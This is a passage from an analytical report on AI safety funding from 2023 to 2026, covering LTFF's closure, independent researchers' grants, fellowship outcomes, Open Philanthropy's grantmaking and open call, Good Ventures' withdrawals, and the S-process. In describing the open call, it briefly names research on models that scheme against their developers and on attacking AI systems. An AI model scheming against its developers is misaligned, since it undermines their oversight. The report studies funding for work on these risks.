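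In *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024), the Long-Term Future Fund describes nine fictionalised proposals from the previous six months that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Four are technical, including one for $65,000 to test how strongly language models pursue goals and one for $6,000 for someone with a job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. Two are about AI governance, two about biosecurity, and one about building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia. None is about agent foundations, but nine examples are too few to show that theorists had stopped applying or that their applications had begun to be rejected.

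LTFF's managers announced in 2026 that they were closing the fund. By then money was no longer the main difficulty. When the fund started in 2017, few other funders had made grants for AI safety. By 2026, several ran large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and training, and donors were looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

The manager who announced the closure gave three main reasons. First, LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations, and they now had other work that they thought more valuable. Second, the manager thought the field needed more hours for reading applications less than it needed people who could notice important ideas that others had missed. Third, the manager considered full-time grantmaking a poor way to develop that ability.

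The third reason was legal. LTFF operated within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and some of the grants the manager liked best created legal or reputational risks for the charity. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy. Over time the manager had begun to consider only grants the charity could easily handle. Policy grants and grants to individuals both made the fund harder to run, and grants to individuals were a large part of LTFF's support for alignment researchers.

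The managers thought the fund's reputation belonged to the people who had run it, so they did not pass on the name. Lowe Lundin instead leads a new fund, the Transformative AI Fund, which receives about a quarter of LTFF's remaining money. It funds early-stage projects that reduce risks from powerful AI, takes applications at any time, and can make small grants to individuals. LTFF's managers wanted people without connections to still have a way to apply.

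They directed the rest of the money mainly to Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. Its donors fund projects together and use the S-process, a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to choose which evaluators to trust. They include Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and several anonymous donors. Most of LTFF's open applications moved to the platform with the applicants' agreement. Habryka and the manager who announced the closure planned to help judge the first round, so that some of the same people would still decide how to spend LTFF donors' money.

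Lightcone Commons expected to give out between $15 million and $25 million in that first round, and to hold another round about every three months. Even the lower figure is more than LTFF paid out in the 16 months to April 2023. Independent researchers applying in 2026 would have found much more money available than in the summer of 2023, though they now had to compete for it with companies and established organisations.

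## Independent researchers living on six- to twelve-month grants

An independent researcher works on alignment outside any company, university or established nonprofit, usually on a personal grant. LTFF was the main source of these grants, so its shortfall in 2023 threatened some people's entire income. Many independent researchers had not planned to work alone. About two months after FTX failed, a researcher at an alignment nonprofit argued on LessWrong that independent work had become the default for anyone who wanted to stay in the field but couldn't find a full-time position.

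### How people became independent

Many independent researchers came through MATS, the mentorship programme whose participants had added to LTFF's queue of applicants. They spent about two months in Berkeley, and in summer 2023 the programme paid them $4,800 a month. Its co-director, Kidd, put the acceptance rate at about 15%. He wrote that many rejected applicants were very capable researchers or engineers who had no better option than MATS, and that independent research would be worse for them.

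AI Safety Camp was easier to join because it was online and part-time, so people could take part alongside a degree or a job. It lasted about three months. Each team worked on a project proposed by a "research lead", who was often not an established researcher. By late 2023, the camp had run eight editions with 74 teams and 251 participants.

Others taught themselves. One person in London described nine months of building skills followed by several months of independent research, during which they narrowly missed getting jobs at DeepMind and Conjecture. They found it hard to know whether to persist with an idea because they got feedback only when they sought it. Another independent researcher felt they had given up income and career prospects. They thought they would get more done in a group, where colleagues could share the routine coding and catch mistakes.

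### A two-year budget

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported on LTFF's grants from May 2023 to March 2024. Some paid for a single expense. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent chips for testing whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn research they had already posted on LessWrong into academic papers. Others paid the recipient's salary. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $6,700 a month. A self-employed researcher normally has to pay tax, insurance and pension contributions out of such a stipend.

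A researcher on these terms has to start looking for the next grant long before the current one ends. LTFF took two months on average to decide, so suppose the researcher applies at the end of the fourth month, after two weeks of writing the application, and spends a quarter of the wait applying for jobs and other grants. This takes one month of the six, so the stipend pays for five months of research at $8,000 each. The application can describe only three and a half months of results.

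The table applies the same assumptions to two years at Smith's rate of pay. It also assumes that each renewal has an 80% chance of success, which is a guess, and that the researcher doesn't apply again at the end.

| Length of each grant | Renewals | Months lost to reapplying | Months of research | Cost per month of research | Chance of funding for the full two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 | 7 | 17 | $9,400 | 21% |
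| 6 months | 3 | 3 | 21 | $7,600 | 51% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 23 | $7,000 | 80% |

During the Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall, a donor proposed that it give people three-month grants, covering part of what they asked for, and pay the rest once larger donations arrived. A fund manager replied that even a 12-month grant was "already quite rough" for an independent researcher. The manager expected many people on three-month grants to spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some to leave for universities or companies.

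Late decisions made this worse. LTFF promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four, but some applicants waited longer. According to one critic in Zhang's question-and-answer thread, applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the deadline and then wait for weeks. An experienced fundraiser replied that ordinary foundations take three to six months. That is a fair defence of LTFF's speed, but charities can often pay their staff from other grants while they wait. An independent researcher whose answer comes a month late may have no income for that month. One MATS graduate who had spent years applying for AI safety jobs wrote that short-term grants had been too stressful.

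### Why so many people applied at once

A training programme can turn a good engineer into a junior alignment researcher in a few months. Creating a job for that person takes much longer, because existing organisations hire only a few people a year and new ones need experienced researchers to lead them. As a result, many people who finished their training at the same time in 2023 failed to find jobs and applied to the same small funds. LTFF's managers described the applications from MATS participants as highly urgent.

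The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) approved 19.3% of the applications it decided between May 2023 and March 2024, down from 37.4% in the previous 16 months. Approvals fell from about 20 a month to 14, but the average grant stayed at just under $40,000. Habryka had wondered whether the fund should cut stipends, but it supported fewer people instead. In November 2023, the fund published proposals it had narrowly rejected, including $25,000 for a machine learning engineer to continue work on a language model that plays chess and on ways of interpreting it.

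One commenter on LessWrong did not see this competition as a problem, noting that many doctoral programmes accept fewer than 10% of applicants and that independent alignment research was still easier to fund than most other independent research. But the commenter worried that a shortage of grants would push people towards safety teams at AI companies, where better pay and prestige might make it harder for them to judge their options impartially. In the question-and-answer thread, one LTFF manager urged rejected applicants to keep working in their spare time, look for other funders, or earn money and donate it, and asked them not to take jobs making AI systems more capable at the leading companies.

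### Where the trainees went

MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who had replied by mid-2024, about 35 had jobs or internships in alignment, 21 were doing alignment research independently, and one was working on AI capabilities. The rest were doing something else, including one postdoctoral researcher in another field who thought about alignment in their spare time.

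Only 46% of the programmes' alumni responded, and people who had left the field were probably less likely to reply. Of those who responded, 78% were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if every non-respondent had left, to 90%, if none had. Some of the independent researchers may have preferred to work alone, but 39% of all respondents said that job recommendations would help them.

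Several respondents had founded organisations, such as Timaeus, that could employ others. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not have existed without MATS. Such organisations eased the shortage of jobs, but each needed its own donor.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 20 respondents from the 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts, 18 had received funding after the programme, but only 16 of 63 from the winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 cohorts had. Some of this drop must come from timing, since the latest participants had barely finished. More of them may also have gone straight into jobs. The survey can't show which employers gained, because most respondents are counted both at AI safety organisations and at leading AI companies. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

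Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships. Clay found that about 80% were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He estimated that another 4.5%, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. About 11% had gone on to a second fellowship, which may mean that one was not enough to get them a job.

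Clay, who used LinkedIn profiles, AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as AI safety, warned that these results were rough. His data also can't show how many people moved from technical research to governance, because several of the fellowships train people for governance, and someone who switched would still count as working in AI safety. Such moves were uncommon between fellowships. Only four people took part in both MATS and the Talos Network, a governance fellowship, but people can take policy jobs without doing a second fellowship.

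One MATS respondent was already working on AI policy in the US government, and another was considering governance because so few people in that field had technical knowledge. But a third said that without MATS they would probably not have gone into technical research.

Some people combined technical work with governance. LTFF paid $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree in computer science at Stanford, where he had previously led the alignment group. He studied technical methods that could support AI governance. He counts as technical by his funding and training, but his subject came from the interest in governance.

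### AI Safety Camp asks for money

Training programmes were also short of money. In June 2023 AI Safety Camp froze a year's salary for three staff. It had already set aside $255,000 in case the FTX estate demanded its grants back, enough to pay for the cheapest version of its next edition four times over.

Late that year AI Safety Camp's organisers published an appeal with two budgets. The cheaper, at $58,000, would pay two people for four months and nothing to participants. The other, at $313,000, would pay three organisers for six months and give small stipends to about 165 participants. The organisers were running the current edition as volunteers and said they would not run another without funding. By January 2024, the camp had received €5,000 from one donor and offers of $7,000 from five others through Manifund, a website where projects appeal for money in public. It would lose the $7,000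 unless it raised another $21,000.

The organisers eventually raised $65,500 on Manifund for the tenth edition. In the year to December 2024 they also received $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from evaluators working for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for a total of $103,000. The edition went ahead, but only participants in low-income countries could receive stipends.

In December 2024 Remmelt Ellen, Linda Linsefors and Robert Kralisch published AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case* for an eleventh edition. They said $15,000 would let them support ten projects without a full programme, $40,000 would pay for 25 and $70,000 for 35. With $300,000 they could run 40 projects and pay stipends to more than 150 people, at a total cost of about $2,000 per person. They had received 405 applications for the tenth edition, 65% more than for the ninth.

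The same person had assessed the camp for both LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and told the organisers that he wasn't very interested in most of its projects. He later explained that he had liked the earlier camps but was unexcited by almost all the new research leads, whose quality seemed much lower than before. Funding only the few good teams had been an option, but he recommended against it.

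Part of the camp had also moved away from technical research. Ellen believes that nobody can make advanced AI safe, and he runs a stream of projects on restricting or stopping its development. The manager disliked this advocacy, and the technical funder that refused the camp money also had doubts about its technical projects.

Former participants defended the camp. One thought it was less valuable than MATS but about 50 times cheaper. Another, who worked at Apollo Research, said four of the six people on his interpretability team had attended a camp. A critic replied that the camp's projects had produced only two listed papers since 2022, neither at a leading conference. Linsefors argued that papers were a poor measure because the camp mainly existed to train people, including those whose talent MATS didn't yet recognise and those who couldn't take the time to attend MATS.

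The organisers' two appeals also list the grants that the camp's projects later received. The total rose from $613,000 in the first list to about $1.4 million in the second. Of the $765,000 added, $584,000 went to one project on policy proposals for high-risk AI, $135,000 to work arguing that advanced AI cannot be safe, and only $26,000 to a clearly technical alignment project. Policy work therefore gained most of the new money, but nearly all of its gain went to one team, and the lists don't show how many technical teams applied and failed.

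### Arguments over funding independents

The main objection is that junior researchers need supervision. The LessWrong commenter who called independent work the default could think of no other field in which beginners worked alone without a clear structure. Without more experienced colleagues, a beginner may spend months on a bad idea and have little to show for it, whereas even a mediocre doctorate is a qualification. LTFF's managers shared some of this worry. When they compared Mukobi with MATS graduates who wanted to work independently, they thought a master's degree carried fewer personal risks because universities offer more social support.

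The results are also hard to judge. In the 2024 MATS survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, though most often as a post on LessWrong. The best-known success among LTFF's independent grantees, Smith and Hoagy Cunningham's work on sparse autoencoders, is disputed. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang thought that research on this method, by independents and by Anthropic, was among the most important progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence for others to build on.

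Supporters reply that independents can follow ideas that organisations would ignore. One answered the comparison with other fields by pointing out that Einstein did some of his most important work without an academic supervisor, and argued that lone researchers do best before a field has settled on its methods. Linsefors thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had considered yet, and that funders should therefore let people pursue their own ideas.

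Sparse autoencoders are weak evidence for this, since Anthropic was pursuing almost the same idea. The work on them does suggest that a small grant can prepare someone for a job, and Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independents who worked on the method. Theorists are a better example, because their work needs little computing power and few organisations would employ someone like John Wentworth to do it. But theory is also where a lone researcher has the most trouble finding out whether an idea is good.

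One LTFF manager argued that an additional alignment researcher costs about $100,000 a year, and that paying for one indefinitely is equivalent to spending $1 million now at a 10% annual discount rate. The manager expected most of the benefit to come from the chance that the researcher would turn out to be surprisingly good. On this view, a fund should support many beginners briefly and continue with the few who do well. That is a good reason to keep first grants short, but it doesn't justify making someone who has already done well reapply every six months.

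### New grants for individuals by 2026

In 2025 Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in total, an average of roughly $26,000. It can pay within days, and its regrantors decide independently, much as the FTX Future Fund's did. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. It started with about $400,000 and planned to increase this tenfold. LTFF is closing, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also accepts applications from individuals.

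The number of people seeking places in the field grew too. MATS had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kidd. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and about 120 (roughly 5%) received offers. A language model screened the initial applications and scored the rest, and mentors then chose from the remaining applicants.

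MATS, which used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Theory is still one of the five tracks applicants can choose, alongside experimental research, policy and strategy, technical governance, and computing infrastructure.

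## Open Philanthropy's technical programme and its shortage of grantmakers

In September 2023, while the Long-Term Future Fund was still looking for donors, Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety but had only one person, Ajeya Cotra, to judge proposals for technical research. She described the situation on the Effective Altruism Forum because she kept hearing that money for AI safety was very tight.

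She wrote that Open Philanthropy saw many projects worth funding, including new organisations, academic research and renewals of earlier grants. But someone who started an alignment organisation because of her post might still struggle to get a grant.

### One person for technical grants

Claire Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy, which tried to bring more people into the field, sometimes paid for technical training. Cotra assessed large technical grants, such as those for new research organisations. She had no staff. Max Nadeau was due to join her in October, and she expected to need several more months to build a proper team.

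Cotra moved from research to grantmaking in autumn 2022, around the time FTX failed. For the first few months she worked full-time on applications from people who had lost FTX funding, most of them professors. After that she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and looking at proposals that Open Philanthropy's advisers sent her. She tried to keep some hours free for hiring and for working out which research mattered most.

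Researchers whom Open Philanthropy's advisers did not know had no obvious way to apply to its technical programme and could easily go unnoticed. Zabel's team ran open calls for applications, but Cotra had deliberately not opened one, because she could not have kept up with the replies. Most of the proposals she never read were therefore uninvited. This fits the small overlap between LTFF's applicants and Open Philanthropy's.

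Cotra said that Open Philanthropy would ask more of someone who wanted to start an organisation than of the same person applying for money to do a doctorate. In its experience, funding new organisations had often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young, and grants to academics or people changing career had caused fewer. Cotra was very unsure whether the higher bar for founders was the right policy. Senior staff hadn't had time to settle one, so she had to think each proposal through from scratch, which made her more reluctant to start on one. The higher bar also slowed the creation of jobs for trainees.

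In October Cotra said that a good grantmaking team should know the most promising 5% to 30% of people and groups in its field, hear about most plausible newcomers, and seriously consider a large share of them. It should also check later what its large grants had produced. She said her own team fell far short of this and had not even had time to get to know academics who might take up safety research.

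### How the programme lost its staff

Open Philanthropy had spent over $300 million on AI risk in about ten years, and one reader was surprised that so few people made the grants. Cotra's history of the programme partly explains the shortage. Open Philanthropy had funded technical safety research since 2015, at first under Daniel Dewey. Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019, and Nick Beckstead later ran the team, with Asya Bergal working on it half-time. In 2021 Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson all left for other jobs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, then handled the larger grants, such as Redwood Research's, and Bergal handled the smaller ones, until they too moved to other work.

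So the team had emptied well before public interest in AI policy surged. The programme also changed direction each time its leadership changed. By October 2023 Cotra had closed most of the old programmes and was starting almost from scratch, mainly with groups formed in 2021 or later or experiments that had only recently become possible. A theorist who had convinced an earlier grantmaker would have had to make the case again to a new one.

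Replacing the people who left was difficult. In *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer thread with Open Philanthropy's staff, Luke Muehlhauser, who led its governance grants, said it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants rather than do more technical work. Pay may have contributed. Open Philanthropy aimed to set salaries at the 75th percentile of those at other large foundations. A questioner pointed out that technical safety researchers at nonprofits could earn up to about $400,000, and that San Francisco Bay Area train police could earn $203,000. Open Philanthropy replied that it had already raised the advertised pay for its technical roles somewhat and was planning a separate pay scale for them. Its advertisements that autumn offered generalists on the technical team about $149,000 to $189,000.

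### The governance team in the same years

Muehlhauser had led governance grantmaking since about 2019. For several years he hesitated to hire because his strategy kept changing and a new person's job might disappear. In 2022 he had so much work that he hired anyway, without advertising publicly. He came to think he should have begun expanding the team by 2021 at the latest. The governance team still started to grow about a year before the technical one. The table compares the two teams in October 2023, using Cotra's figures and the targets in Open Philanthropy's job advertisements from that autumn.

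| | Technical safety | Governance and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 5 |
| Leader in post since | Autumn 2022 | About 2019 |
| Annual grants | About $25 million in 2022, and a similar amount by October 2023 | Over $100 million (target) |

The governance figure was a target that the team was probably well short of, since Cotra's grants alone would be more than half of McAleese's estimate for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023. Even if the team had met it, each member would have accounted for $20 million a year, while Cotra had recommended about $25 million in ten months nearly alone. The technical programme was small because it had so few people, each of whom was already recommending large sums.

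The governance team was also short of people. Muehlhauser said its members were all overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities. Cotra also considered Zabel's team overstretched, although it had eight people.

Cotra thought her programme could readily double its grants with more staff. If she was right, governance grants did not reduce technical funding at Open Philanthropy in 2023, because the technical programme could have had more money than it was spending. She was recruiting at the time, so she had a reason to stress the room for growth. Open Philanthropy had also raised its funding bar after FTX failed, which suggests that money was somewhat short across all its causes.

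Staff numbers do not fully explain the level of funding, however. Cotra noted that technical grants were considerably larger in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, when more people worked on them. One grantmaker can maintain spending by concentrating on large organisations and familiar applicants, so a staff shortage would most affect small or unfamiliar projects.

The two teams competed for some of the same people. The governance team was advertising for a specialist in technical AI governance, a field that includes security features on AI chips, audits of private models and tests for dangerous capabilities. One of its ideal candidates was a machine learning researcher who wanted to move into policy. Cotra's team was looking for people with similar training. It also wanted a specialist in a subfield of technical research, such as interpretability, attacks on AI systems or theoretical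 alignment research, so the job would not necessarily go to an expert in theory.

### Good Ventures withdraws from some causes

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, but most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new ones in the near future. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Open Philanthropy had planned to give about $700 million in 2023, and 5% of that is $35 million, spread across areas ranging from AI to farm animals.

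Good Ventures said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin and that they wanted to focus on fewer strategies they believed in more strongly. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

The announcement did not list the sub-causes, and neither did Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, which passed on the news and apologised to the grantees. Readers pieced together a partial list, which included wild animals, shrimp and other invertebrates, and the question of whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally. Late that year Benjamin Todd, who had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, described the categories connected with AI in his own terms:

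- The rationality community, a network of people around the LessWrong forum who try to reason better and who were among the first to worry about AI. Todd named LessWrong, Lightcone Infrastructure, MIRI, and two organisations that run workshops and camps.
- Many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation.
- Problems that would remain even if AI systems were aligned, such as digital sentience or how to regulate explosive economic growth.
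- Programmes for high school students.

The Republican-leaning groups that lost Good Ventures funding worked on policy, which is some evidence against the idea that Good Ventures was moving money from technical research to governance. Todd's list shows that by late 2024 MIRI could not expect money from Good Ventures, but it does not show that a grant to MIRI ended that year or that the decision concerned MIRI's mathematics.

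### Why the rationality community was on the list

Moskovitz answered questions for hours in the discussion under Berger's post. He said that every cause took energy and attention as well as money, and that he found this harder to bear where he lacked conviction. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without becoming convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. But he accepted the anxiety that came with his national political donations, including fear of retaliation, because he believed in them.

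He also objected to the rationality community itself. He thought its members accepted people with fringe opinions as long as at least one of those people's opinions was both unpopular and true. He held himself responsible for what his grantees did with his money, and felt the public did too. He had first tried to deal with individual grants, but could not predict which ones would later trouble him. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, though he accepted that funding it might do good on balance.

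Habryka replied that this was closer to a blacklist of methods and associations than to a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority for Good Ventures, yet it apparently could no longer get a grant. He wanted funders to judge his work by its effect on AI risk. He also warned that people working on other causes would become afraid to follow unusual arguments. He thought early support for MIRI, LessWrong and research on decision theory had helped attract donors such as Jaan Tallinn to AI risk. Moskovitz doubted this and thought a different approach could have attracted many more donors.

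Habryka and Moskovitz agreed that relying on one donor was unhealthy, though Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had helped cause the problem. He said that about 14 months earlier, Lightcone had asked it for money to run Lightspeed Grants. After six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him it would not fund any Lightcone project except LessWrong. Moskovitz said he also wanted more donors, regretted the lost time, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it.

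Habryka thought Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer make a substantial share of the grants they considered best. Berger accepted that the share was "non-trivial" but said that whether it was "huge" was a matter of judgement. In a podcast introduced in the forum post *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), Habryka dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024 and blamed Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation. Moskovitz had already rejected that description as too narrow, saying that energy, attention, stress and political influence all constrained him more than money did.

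The dates Habryka gives overlap with the rise of AI policy, so there may be an indirect link. A donor who wants influence in Washington has more reason to avoid embarrassing grantees than one who only funds mathematics. But Moskovitz did not give this as his reason, and his complaints about the rationality community concerned its norms and members. The withdrawal seems to have come mainly from a loss of confidence in that community, along with worry about reputation and a wish to manage less.

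### Agent foundations and the funding bar

Todd separately listed work that Good Ventures had not ruled out but was not funding, or not funding fully. It included think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear under American influence, and political campaigns, which foundations may not support. Technical nonprofits such as FAR AI did receive money, but Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving this area too little, partly because it had struggled to hire. It was also likely to miss new organisations needing under $250,000, individuals, and anyone who needed a quick answer.

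Todd gave most agent foundations work as his example of projects that fell below Open Philanthropy's bar. MIRI faced a different obstacle, because Good Ventures had stopped funding its category, whatever a grantmaker thought of a particular proposal. A theorist elsewhere could still apply, but Open Philanthropy would probably judge the research not promising enough. Todd noted that Open Philanthropy's judgements could be wrong and that some of the rejected work might deserve support.

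Both kinds of refusal had similar consequences, because Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Todd guessed that organisations in the categories it did not fund could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. Both figures are one evaluator's estimates, from a post encouraging other donors to fill the gaps.

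In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures had partly reversed its position and would again consider funding research on whether AI systems have moral standing, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as broad research about the future. Berger did not mention the rationality community or agent foundations, but Moskovitz's money returned to those circles in 2026 through Lightcone Commons.

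### The open call of 2025

By late 2024 Open Philanthropy had hired more people for its technical team, and early in 2025 it launched the kind of open call that Cotra had been unable to run. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through the call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and more if the applications were good enough. In all of 2022 it had recommended about $25 million for technical safety.

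Anyone could begin an application until 15 April by submitting a 300-word summary. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks, invite the strongest applicants to write a full proposal, and decide about two months after the summary was submitted. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. This was a sensible use of scarce evaluators, since they could reject weak ideas after reading a page.

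Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing, a single project, a new professor's laboratory or a whole organisation. New organisations had to meet a higher standard, as they had in 2023. Open Philanthropy directed individuals seeking a career in the field to its separate programme for training and career changes. A $40,000 request from an independent researcher to LTFF would have been just below Open Philanthropy's usual range.

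The call covered 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy marked some as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for others.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending AI systems | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Understanding what goes on inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
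| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **21** | **8** | **3** |

The call did include theory, mostly in the small group on trust from first principles, which had two areas. One, a favourite, was how to estimate the probability of very rare behaviour from a model's internal structure. A million tests will almost certainly miss a disastrous behaviour that occurs once in a billion uses, so researchers need a way to calculate the risk without observing it. The other was theoretical work on why training produces one kind of model rather than another, including how likely it is to produce a model that schemes against its developers.

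Agent foundations was not among the 21 listed research areas. The closest were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more intelligent than people. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for both and encouraged applicants to choose other areas if they could. It expected to fund some research outside the list but gave priority to the listed areas.

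Open Philanthropy expected many techniques that work on systems near human level to fail on far more capable ones, and thought that solving this would require fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. This reasoning might have led it to be more generous to theorists, but fundamental proposals are hard to judge, and a funder could reasonably demand more of an idea that nobody can test for years. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, and did not claim to rank research by importance. A shortage of evaluators can affect what a funder supports as well as how much it spends. If the staff have mostly worked on language models, they will find it easier to recognise good experiments on language models.

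Open Philanthropy already had an open call for governance work when the technical one began. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* invited proposals in six areas, including law, international agreements and company policy, and accepted applications from individuals. It also covered technical governance, so an engineer working on ways to verify what a chip is doing could fit there better than in the technical call.

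### What Coefficient Giving's totals include

Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, partly to show that it now worked with many donors. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that it had directed over $1 billion that year, more than 50% above the year before. Over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the 2024 amount. These figures cover every cause, including global health and farm animals.

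A digest of AI safety funders compiled in 2026 puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding at about $400 million in 2025, across 226 grants, and forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. Berger's $1 billion figure, by contrast, covers all causes in 2025. The compiler warns that many of the digest's numbers are best guesses.

The $400 million is the sum of published grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one for "navigating transformative AI" and one for opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks. It excludes unpublished grants. According to a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's AI work covers technical research, governance and policy, and capacity building. Judging by the catastrophic risks fund's broad name, some of its grants may have little to do with AI. The total also includes money for other grantmakers, such as BlueDot Impact.

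It is therefore hard to tell from the total how much alignment researchers received. Only 6% of $400 million would match the technical grants of 2022, and Open Philanthropy planned to spend more than that through its open call alone. Technical research almost certainly received more money from the funder in 2025 than in 2022, although its share may have fallen.

By the digest's count, about 70 people work on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. In October 2023 it had 15 people on its technical, governance and capacity-building teams, not all of whom worked only on AI. It has many more people to judge proposals than when Cotra worked alone. But its average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, and according to the digest it finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. A researcher who needs a year's salary and knows none of its staff may still have a better chance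 with a smaller fund.

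## Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and its governance priorities

Groups that lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 could still apply to Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn openly supports restricting AI development. The fund publishes its grants, so readers can check whether his interest in governance took money from alignment research.

### What Tallinn asked for

Before AI policy became a popular subject, Tallinn was already telling applicants what he wanted to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) linked to a statement of the areas that interested him most. He issued a new statement for the next round in mid-2023, and the fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) published it beside one from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI and had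 begun co-funding the rounds that year. The 2023 announcement also let companies apply for the first time, if they wanted the money for a charitable purpose.

By 2024 Tallinn's published priorities included six restrictions on AI: certification for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and a global off-switch. Some of these need technical as well as legal work. That year the fund ran a separate round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", features built into AI chips that could enforce limits on how people use them. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) reports a total of $4.1 million, including $2.7 million from Tallinn. In 2025, when a critic complained that the six measures were too soft on AI companies, Tallinn agreed that the list badly needed updating.

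In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund still describes Tallinn's priorities as a guide that its assessors may depart from. Its newest project is a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that start inspecting each other's security before deploying new models. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* also includes plans for small rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so AI is no longer the only cause with its own budget.

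### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Recommenders estimate how much value each extra dollar would bring to each applicant, and the funder decides how far to follow each recommender.

Suppose Tallinn has $400,000 to give and trusts two recommenders, A and B, equally. Three groups apply. The recommenders score the value of giving each group a first $100,000, and then a second $100,000.

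| Group | A: first $100,000 | A: second $100,000 | B: first $100,000 | B: second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theorists | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| AI policy group | 4 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Team testing AI models | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The recommenders take turns. A first gives $100,000 to the theorists, whom she scores highest, and B gives $100,000 to the policy group. On their second turns, A gives the theorists another $100,000 because she scores that grant 6 and a grant to the testers 5, and B does the same for the policy group. The theorists and the policy group end up with $200,000 each, and the testers get nothing.

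If Tallinn instead decides to follow B for $300,000 and A for only $100,000, the theorists get $100,000, the policy group $200,000 and the testers $100,000. The theorists lose half their money, although neither recommender thinks any less of them.

The real process uses much finer steps, and the recommenders discuss and revise their scores over several meetings. Tallinn helps choose the recommenders and can adjust the final amounts, so he can move money towards governance even though the recommenders are free to ignore his priorities.

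The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This benefits theorists, because few people can judge their work and those few may disagree. If the fund had averaged the scores above, the theorists would have received nothing. An artificial "mean recommender" has used such an average since 2024, but it allocated only $1.69 million of that year's money.

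### Where the money went

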